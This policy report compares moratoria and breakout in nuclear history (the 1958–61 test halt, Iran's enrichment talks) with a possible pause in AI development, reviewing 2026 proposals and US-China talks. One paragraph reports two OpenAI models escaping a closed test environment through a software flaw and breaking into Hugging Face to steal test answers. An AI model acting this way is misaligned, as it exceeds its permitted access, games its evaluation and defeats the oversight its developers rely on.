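# Advancing during negotiations: nuclear cases and what they imply for a pause in AI development

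## What breakout means, and which AI pauses have been proposed

From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. On 1 September 1961, with the talks still open, the Soviet Union began a long new series of tests, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. No treaty forbade either step, because the countries had only declared that they would stop testing, and the United States had announced at the end of 1959 that it considered itself free to resume.

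Other states have since built up a capability while negotiating over it. Iran expanded its uranium enrichment during years of talks about limiting it. North Korea froze a plutonium reactor under a 1994 agreement with the United States but meanwhile worked on uranium as a second route to a bomb. The American record is mixed too. The United States left its nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still confirming Iranian compliance, and it was late in delivering what it had promised North Korea.

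A pause in AI development would face a similar problem. It would hold only as long as each party believed the others were not using it to get ahead, and the parties would be openly competing companies and states. The nuclear cases provide an unusually well documented record of what parties did during a halt or a negotiation and how much outsiders could see at the time, though they cannot settle how an AI pause would go.

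### The terms

A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity. It is often voluntary and uninspected, and the parties usually intend it to last only during talks. Without inspections, each party depends on the others' word and on what it can observe from a distance.

Breakout is a move past an agreed or expected limit, made fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. A covert advance also goes past a limit, but relies on secrecy rather than speed. A party that hedges formally observes a halt while keeping or building the ability to resume quickly.

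These differ in whether a limit forbade the activity, whether the party hid it, and whether it was the thing itself or preparation for it. In a dispute, people tend to call all of them cheating.

| | Did a limit forbid it? | Did the party hide it? | The thing itself, or preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes, by agreement or by settled expectation | Not necessarily | The thing itself |
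| Covert advance | Yes | Yes | Usually the thing itself |
| Hedging | No | Sometimes | Preparation |
| Advance where no limit applies yet | No | Often not | The thing itself |

The bottom row has no settled name, but a party can gain a good deal there without breaking its word. The answers can also differ within a single episode. The Soviet explosions of September 1961 were actual tests rather than preparation, and they were done openly, against the other parties' expectations. The work that must have come before them, such as building the devices and readying the test sites, broke no declaration. A critic who treats the tests and the preparation as the same will look for the wrong remedy, because better detection helps against a covert advance but not against preparation that the rules permit.

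Breakout time is how long a party would need to get from its permitted position to the forbidden capability. The response window is the time left to detect an advance and answer it before it becomes decisive. If a party needs twelve months to reach the forbidden capability and its rivals notice after nine, they have three months to check the report, agree among themselves and act. Hedging shortens the breakout time before the party has done anything forbidden. Once the forbidden work begins, secrecy uses up the response window by delaying detection. The window can also outlast the breakout time, because a capability may not be decisive as soon as a party acquires it. A state with enough material for one bomb, for example, still has to turn it into a weapon that its army can deliver.

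### Enrichment, nuclear tests and training runs

Natural uranium is almost all U-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is U-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. This is usually done with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier U-238 drifts outwards. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through many of them in sequence. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent U-235, while weapons designers want around 90 per cent. Because the same kind of machine can produce both, negotiators argue about how many centrifuges a country may run, how far it may enrich, and how much material it may keep. Inspectors with access to the plant can measure all three.

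In a nuclear test, a state explodes a device to learn whether the design works and how much energy it releases. In the 1950s and 1960s, no government would have put much trust in a new type of warhead without testing it. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, though experts in 1958 disagreed about how reliably they could tell a small explosion from an earthquake. A test happens on a specific date, while preparing for one takes months and leaves less clear evidence.

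A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a vast number of times. In later stages, the program rewards the model for completing tasks. The run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, for weeks or months, and people in the field call this computing capacity compute. The result is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

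AI differs from these nuclear activities in ways that bear on the three questions. The chips that train a new model can also run existing ones for customers, so a busy data centre doesn't prove that a training run is under way. Progress comes from better methods as well as bigger training runs, and researchers can look for those methods in small experiments. A rule that stopped only the largest runs would leave that research legal. No limit exists yet, and its wording would determine whether such research counts as preparation for the limited activity or as the activity itself.

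### The proposals of 2026

As of early December 2026, no pause on frontier AI training is in force, and no governments are formally negotiating one. Scher and colleagues, a group of researchers, have drafted a treaty for a halt. Governments and companies have produced proposals, some voluntary commitments and a dialogue between the United States and China.

The best-known earlier call was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none announced that it would. Other proposals from outside the industry have had no fixed length. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that laboratories should pause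 if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute later gathered more than 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signers would lift the ban only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. A condition that allows a limit to be loosened once it is met is called a relaxation condition.

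The 2026 proposals came from inside the companies. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, and a full pause is its strongest form. Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. In the text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers argue that such automation may be close, that it could outpace humans' ability to control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

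The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, and The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that their statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they do not want a pause but want to be able to have one later, backed by a third party. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, considers this its main strength, because people who disagree about whether it is time to pause can all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the signers had understated the danger to win those signatures, and he objected in particular to the phrase "may need". Both are probably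 right about this feature of the text. The statement has broad support, but that support is for having the option to pause.

By Mowshowitz's count 1,224 people had signed within about a day. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The signers include:

- from Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and several co-founders;
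- from OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen;
- from Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment;
- from Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent. In an early tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, the signers made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of the relevant staff at Google. The list is therefore strong evidence that senior researchers are worried, but weak evidence about the workforce as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum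 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

During a test in a closed environment, two OpenAI models found an unknown software flaw and used it to reach the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan links alarm over this incident to the appeal to government. Experts told her that no company can credibly slow down by itself, and that the laboratories want a neutral body to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

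### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In September Amodei published an essay proposing his own plan, which Chen (2026) covered in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. The fullest press account is an Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). It describes a plan that starts with companies, then extends to democracies, and then to rival states.

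First, frontier companies would give independent evaluators employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could observe safety practices from within. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this immediately, whatever other companies did. Next, the leading companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. Finally, the United States and its partners would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China.

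Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Getting rival states to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop improved versions of themselves. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast sacrifices little strategic advantage and may add a lot of safety, and he compared the idea with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison holds for incentives, since each party gives up less under a cap than under a ban. But each side can count the other's missiles, whereas a speed limit leaves training legal and restricts only the rate of self-improvement, which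 somebody would first have to define and measure.

The plan is therefore not a pause. Amodei's condition for supporting an actual pause is stricter. It must include a verifiable global freeze that covers China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, and he warns against the United States delaying on its own. Such a freeze would require every serious competitor to join and each to be able to check on the others, and no existing arrangement meets either requirement.

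Altman called the outside evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow suit. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but added that his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. The Associated Press also named Musk among the industry leaders who had said within a few days of one another that AI development needs to slow down, though this does not commit him to any particular measure. The position of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, is less clear. Some of his colleagues signed the July statement, but neither he nor Altman is among the prominent signers Mowshowitz lists. All of these companies kept training new models.

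After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, President Trump said that he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and he named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). His administration has nevertheless held back individual models. According to Nolan, in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay and stagger the release of another after officials judged its capabilities similar. These measures restricted who could use a finished model, and neither company had to stop a training run. The episode shows that Washington can act quickly against a product, but not whether it would act against development.

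The closest thing to a federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, not just AI that exceeds human ability. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps limits training, though auditors of this kind could one day help verify such a limit.

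### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China decided to open new talks on AI safety when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Two days later, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that there was room to cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

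The Washington summit that week went much as he expected. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, but used the term "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The matching announcements are good evidence that the dialogue and the channel are agreed policy on both sides.

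They are also modest. An incident channel lets one government warn another after something goes wrong, but it does not restrict anyone's research. In mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is a case for starting this small. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to improvise one.

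Bessent set out American expectations on 10 November, a week before the leaders met again. As The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises them, both sides would compare methods for testing advanced models and have a direct line for serious incidents, while continuing to compete. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes explicit that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow development.

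Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), lists AI among the subjects discussed but mentions no AI agreement among the results. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither the Xinhua nor the Reuters article mentions such an agreement, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules the same day. He could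 oppose global rules and still have reached a private understanding with Xi, but without a published text, the BigGo report is weak evidence that he did.

On the day of the meeting, a new US rule took effect that further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. Some analysts also see delay on the Chinese side. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted by AsiaOne, thinks Beijing aimed to drag things out and keep talking. A former Chinese diplomat says in the same report that China has learned to fulfil its promises step by step, never all at once. Both governments are protecting their positions while they talk. This isn't breakout, or even hedging, because there is no limit to cross or halt to observe. But if formal talks on a pause began, both governments would already be in the habit of protecting their positions during talks.

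Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A former diplomat expects the meeting to focus on stability and make little progress on substance.

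## Preparing to resume: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public fear of the fallout grew with each series. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests unilaterally. Before President Eisenhower followed, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask scientists whether a ban could be verified. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces what happened next through declassified American documents.

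The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Its report was vague about who would staff the posts and how the supervising body would decide to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Diplomats argued over both points for the next three years.

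A day after the Geneva meeting of experts ended, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The halt could then continue year by year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress. Khrushchev accepted 31 October as the opening date for talks but did not agree to a moratorium, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a history by a physicist who had helped run the American tests.

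All three countries hurried to test before the talks began. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 20 September and continued until 3 November, three days after the talks opened. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) replied that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold off for the time being and hoped the Soviet Union would too. The three countries therefore halted testing in parallel, without a common text or an agreed list of what the halts covered.

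### The dispute over inspection

The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any tremor that might have been a test. The Soviets wanted a veto over such visits and wanted the host country to provide most of the staff at control posts.

In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers made the dispute worse by announcing that many more earthquakes were indistinguishable from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The advisers based this on data from American underground tests the previous autumn. The Soviet delegation called it a diversion and refused to reopen the technical findings. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles admitted privately that the reversal would look to the Soviets like a breach of faith. The Soviet delegation was right to challenge the numbers, but the error was an honest one. US Air Force analysts had considerably overestimated how many small earthquakes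 occur in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that no one noticed for years.

The two sides still came fairly close to an agreement. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested fixing the number of inspections in advance, so that each one wouldn't need a vote. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and put a temporary moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

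In March 1961 the Soviet delegation withdrew its consent to a single administrator for the control system and proposed a three-man executive instead, which would in effect have given the Soviet member a veto. In May the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections a year to 12, but the Soviet Union would still accept only three. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have found the Soviet Union in a relatively weak position, so his fear was probably more than a pretext.

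### Promises that did not match

In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halts to the end of the year. The Soviet government responded by pledging not to resume testing unless the Western powers did so first, as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Atom Tests* (1959). Time magazine pointed out that the Americans then had to either resume first and take the propaganda loss or let the halt continue.

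On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume testing after the end of the year, promising only to announce any resumption in advance. Meanwhile it would continue weapons research, development and "laboratory-type experimentation". In January 1960 Khrushchev renewed his pledge that the Soviet Union would not resume testing first.

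France had not promised to refrain from testing. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. These tests gave the Soviet Union a real grievance, but they make a poor case that its pledge of August 1959 had lapsed. The Soviet Union had pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did. France could be counted among them because it belonged to NATO, and Moscow complained that the Americans and British were prolonging the talks while an ally tested for them. But the pledge concerned powers resuming tests, and France had never tested before. The pledge also offered a treaty only to the American and British governments. Moreover, the Soviet Union waited eighteen months after the first French explosion before it resumed testing.

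### The resumption

In July 1961 Khrushchev called a special meeting at the Kremlin and announced that he had decided to end the moratorium, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Only Andrei Sakharov, a leading weapons designer, objected openly. He argued that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security. According to sakharov.space, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

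At the end of the same month Khrushchev told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists were pressing him to test but that he had so far put off the decision. This was false if the Kremlin meeting had already taken place. The talks in Geneva went on for another month.

On 28 August 1961 the American ambassador at the Geneva talks put forward two new treaty proposals. The same day, the Soviet authorities warned aircraft to keep out of an area over Siberia. In a radio broadcast at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, already 31 August in Moscow, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records that American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand. The White House (1961) replied about two hours after the broadcast, accusing the Soviet government of abandoning serious negotiations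 so that it would be free to test.

The Soviet Union set off the first explosion on 1 September. By the American count in Ogle's book, it fired 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (a thousand kilotons). On 30 October it exploded the largest bomb in history, usually put at 50 megatons, though the American count put it at 63. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), Khrushchev had assured the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the biggest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons.

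On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests immediately, without requiring new inspections. The Soviet Union tested again on the 4th and 5th, and on the 5th Kennedy ordered American testing to resume underground. The first test took place in Nevada on 15 September. General Betts, who directed military work at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American warheads, had told the laboratories that testing on schedule was more important than collecting data. American atmospheric tests didn't resume until the spring of 1962, because the United States had dismantled most of its Pacific test organisation during the halt. Together, the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

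### The intelligence estimate of 7 September

A week after the announcement, American intelligence agencies finished a secret assessment of why the Soviet Union had resumed testing. The State Department has published it as *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). The agencies identified two sets of motives that had come together over the summer.

Soviet military motives for testing had been growing for some time. Designers wanted to test very large warheads as well as small, light ones, and to use less nuclear material in each. The agencies thought missile defence was probably the most urgent need. They doubted that testing could produce usable new weapons within a few months, but the Soviet military might want to check that untested weapons already in its stockpile worked.

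The political motive was Berlin, where Khrushchev was threatening to change the status of the western sectors on his own if the Western powers would not agree to it. They had responded with firmness and military preparations. Since midsummer he had tried an air show, a halt to troop reductions and a larger defence budget. None of these changed the Western position, and testing was a stronger demonstration. The estimate therefore places the decision "probably in late July". It adds that preparations at the test sites had been going on for many months but were contingent, meaning that the Soviet leaders could still have decided not to use them.

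The Soviet leaders may not have planned to resume testing first. The agencies believed that since the spring these leaders had expected the United States to resume soon and take the blame, but that by July or August they could see it had not decided to. American officials also worried about being blamed. *National Intelligence Estimate*, an early 1961 estimate in the State Department's collection, predicted that most peoples would see a new American test series as likely to lead the Soviet Union to resume testing. The agencies attributed the timing of the Soviet announcement to a conference of non-aligned countries due to open in Belgrade two days later. The conference would probably oppose any resumption, so it was better to announce the decision before the delegates could condemn it.

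The estimate is good evidence of what Washington believed but weaker evidence of what happened in Moscow. The agencies wrote that they did not yet know enough about the test series to state its purpose. They seem to have inferred the date of the decision largely from the course of the Berlin crisis, though Sakharov's confrontation with Khrushchev does confirm July. Khrushchev gave his own reasons to Nehru on the day the agencies finished their work. He complained about the French tests, called inspection espionage, said that the Soviet Union had tested less than the West, and repeatedly returned to Germany. He was defending himself to a leader who opposed testing, but his account matches the agencies' on Berlin and on the wish for stronger weapons.

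If the agencies had the sequence right, the slow work of preparing to test was finished before anyone decided to resume. The first explosion came about five weeks after late July, and the public had two days' notice. An observer who waited for a sign of the decision would have had very little time to respond. Watching the test sites might have given many months' warning, but it would have shown only that resuming was an option.

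### Did the Soviet Union test in secret?

American officials suspected for much of the halt that Soviet scientists were testing underground. The physicist Edward Teller said publicly that they had been doing so steadily since the halt began. Kennedy asked a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to investigate, and its answer, in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, begins "We do not know". The panel had noticed some suspicious activity, but other technical work could explain it equally well. The Soviet Union could have tested underground without American intelligence detecting it.

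Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, agreed in August that the intelligence was inconclusive, according to a note to a letter by Brown, a Pentagon official. The experts differed over how much a secret programme could have achieved. The panel thought that three to four years of extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union technological superiority if the United States continued not to test. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and his colleague Carson Mark did not believe the Soviet Union had tested in secret. Mark added that explosions small enough to hide could not have changed the strategic balance much.

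The September estimate also left open whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret. If it had, the estimate noted, some of the new explosions would build on the results. Nobody in Washington could establish or rule out a covert advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were already pressing for atmospheric tests, and the possibility of Soviet cheating gave people who wanted American tests an argument that no available evidence could refute.

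### Was it a breach?

The Soviet Union had pledged not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. It broke that pledge by testing on 1 September, when neither the United States nor Britain had resumed. However, the pledge was not part of a treaty or an exchange of promises. The Soviet conduct would have been acceptable under the rule Eisenhower had set for the United States, which was to announce a resumption before testing.

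Kennedy also complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while it was negotiating. This was true, but no declaration by either side forbade preparation, and the United States had been preparing too. In 1959, *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* reported that the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, had ordered preparations for two test series in 1960. He wrote that the larger one would need $30–40 million by the end of October. He held back that money because of the talks, but continued modest work on underground tests, kept the plans for the other tests up to date, and kept buying the equipment that took longest to obtain.

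By the summer of 1961 American test preparations had picked up again. The Atomic Energy Commission drew up a list of test shots and had its contractors work on tunnels in Nevada. Ogle records that officials charged some of this work to Vela Uniform, a programme for studying how to detect underground explosions, and tried to keep it out of the newspapers. Early in August Kennedy ordered preparations for underground tests, but he did not want to test until the world could see that he had done everything possible to get a treaty.

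In this report's terms, both governments hedged, and the Soviet Union then broke out. Soviet preparations went much further and allowed a long series of tests, mostly of a kind the United States could not match for months. At first, the Americans could conduct only a few small tests with poor measurements.

The charge of bad faith is strongest for the weeks between the July decision and the announcement, when Soviet diplomats were still discussing a ban that their leader had decided not to observe. American motives had also been mixed in earlier years. In January 1959 Eisenhower's advisers doubted that Moscow would ever accept a true agreement, and they listed propaganda among their reasons for supporting the halt. Kennedy seems to have sincerely wanted a treaty, and by Ogle's account his anger in August was partly at himself for having believed the Soviets.

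### The small experiments at Los Alamos

The American government also had to decide for itself what counted as a test. In June 1959 two designers at Los Alamos reported that several warheads in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might produce a nuclear explosion if a crash set off the conventional explosive inside them. The laboratory would normally have settled the question with a nuclear test. Instead, it proposed a series of very small experiments that used conventional explosive with too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion in the usual sense.

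*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a Los Alamos report, describes how the experiments were approved. Bradbury insisted that the president understand exactly what the laboratory meant to do, because laboratory staff needed to be sure that the work was honest and in line with national policy. Eisenhower agreed, on the understanding that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The message of approval, dated 31 December 1959, two days after his public statement about the end of the moratorium, included the ruling that this kind of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". The public phrase about laboratory-type experimentation was broad enough to cover the secret programme, though few readers could have guessed that it did.

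Los Alamos ran 35 of these experiments from January 1960, in shafts 50 to 100 feet deep, and the Livermore laboratory ran a smaller number in Nevada. The most energetic released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound of explosive, about one five-millionth of the energy of a one-kiloton test. The government prepared a contingency announcement but never used it. Outsiders learned of the programme only in 1976, from the memoirs of George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser. Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of nuclear testing, then accepted that the experiments had not been bomb tests.

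That seems a fair judgement of their size and main purpose. After the first experiments the laboratory had some weapons refitted with a safer design, and Thorn and Westervelt credit this with preventing a much greater danger when a bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain. But the experiments also had a military by-product. Much of the testing staff had moved to other work within a year of the halt, and the experiments brought a team back together and kept up skills that the laboratory needed in September 1961. Thorn and Westervelt call that capability essential. As weapons scientists who thought a moratorium dangerous for a country that relies on nuclear arms, they had no reason to understate the harm it did. Still, the military benefit they describe does little to support the claim that the experiments were only about safety.

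No Soviet observer could have checked the size or purpose of the explosions, so the Soviet Union would have had to take the United States' word for both. The United States would have been in the same position with similar Soviet work. Agreement on the principle still left the problem of where to set the limit. During negotiations on a complete test ban in the late 1970s, American officials argued at length over which experiments to allow before settling among themselves on a limit of 100 pounds. A halt to large AI training runs would need a similar limit below which small runs were allowed, and each developer would have its own reasons for wanting that limit to be higher.

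### Readiness as a remedy

The three powers gave up on a complete ban in 1963 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving underground tests legal ended most of the dispute over inspectors. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. Burr and Montford recount that the Chiefs approved it once the White House had met their conditions on further testing and better national means of monitoring.

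One of these conditions, Safeguard C, was a direct response to the experience of 1961. It required the United States to stay ready to test in the environments where the treaty had just banned testing. Ogle's history came out of this programme. The leader of the readiness work suggested it as background for people who might one day have to resume testing in a hurry.

Readiness to resume testing can deter a breakout by shortening the period in which the first state to resume gains most. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States took more than half a year to resume atmospheric tests. Had it taken a few weeks, the Soviet Union would have gained less of a lead while facing the same protests abroad. Readiness also makes it easier for a state to keep observing a moratorium, because it can more safely wait for proof of a violation before it acts.

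The record after 1963 does not show how much this mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere but could test underground until the moratoria of the early 1990s, so neither had much need to resume atmospheric tests. The treaty was still holding in 1985, even though American readiness seems to have decayed by then. The foreword to Ogle's book warned that year that underground testing sustained only a small fraction of what a return to atmospheric testing would require.

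To outsiders, the same readiness can look like the first stage of a breakout. In May 1961, Betts warned that any disclosure of the preparations might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith, and he wanted them done quietly. Two months later, the physicist Norman Ramsey told the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee that the country should dig the holes and even place the devices. If the world found out, he thought, it would only see that Washington was serious. After the Soviet tests had begun, the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, still advised against testing almost immediately, partly because doing so would support the Soviet claim that the United States had been preparing all along.

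The Soviet side had already shown how it might react. The Press' *Russia Threatens to Resume A-Tests* (1960) reported that in July 1960 the Soviet delegate at Geneva threatened to resume testing over American research on detecting underground explosions. The American delegate replied that the Soviet delegate had deliberately misrepresented a programme meant mainly to improve detection. Less than a year later, American officials were charging the cost of weapons-test preparations to that programme.

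## Advancing in what is not yet limited: Iran's enrichment

Iran has negotiated over its nuclear programme, with long breaks, since 2003. It is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build nuclear weapons and requires it to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects it. The treaty does not limit how much uranium a member may enrich for peaceful purposes, or to what level, so limits on Iranian enrichment have come from separate agreements and UN Security Council orders. During most of the talks, Iran kept expanding whatever the agreement then in force did not limit.

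| Talks | What Iran froze | What it remained free to do, or treated as free | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05, with Britain, France and Germany | Enrichment; from November 2004 also centrifuge manufacture and uranium conversion | Conversion (disputed) until November 2004; building work | The Isfahan conversion plant, the number of centrifuges, the stock of feed gas |
| 2013–15, with six powers | Enrichment above 5 per cent; installation of more centrifuges | Enrichment up to 5 per cent; existing research | Low-enriched uranium, while the more dangerous stock shrank |
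| 2021–22, in Vienna | Nothing new | Everything in the 2015 deal that Iran said no longer bound it | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent; advanced centrifuges |
| 2025–26, with the United States | Nothing | Enrichment, until the attacks of June 2025 | The 60 per cent stock until June 2025; unknown since |

### A suspension with a gap in it, 2003–05

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had kept secret. In September 2003 the IAEA's board called on Iran to suspend all work related to enrichment. In October the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany travelled to Tehran, where Iran promised them it would do so. On 10 November Iran told the agency that it would stop all activity at Natanz, its enrichment site, and would not produce feed material, the uranium gas that goes into centrifuges.

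Iran was still finishing a conversion plant near Isfahan to make this gas from yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. In April 2004 it announced that it would test the plant's gas production line. The IAEA replied that, given the quantities involved, the test would amount to making feed material. Iran answered that it had never promised not to make any. According to the IAEA's November 2004 account of the exchange, Iran had made that promise six months before this answer.

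The suspension then broke down. According to Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado in *IAEA Board Welcomes EU-Iran Agreement*, Iran argued that the Tehran statement did not explicitly prohibit making the gas. The Europeans considered the bargain void, and Iran then accused them of breaking it. At the end of June, Iran resumed making centrifuge parts. By October it had assembled 135 more rotors, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, for a total of 1,274. It would not let inspectors put seals on the finished rotors, and the agency warned that without seals its monitoring of this work could not be considered effective.

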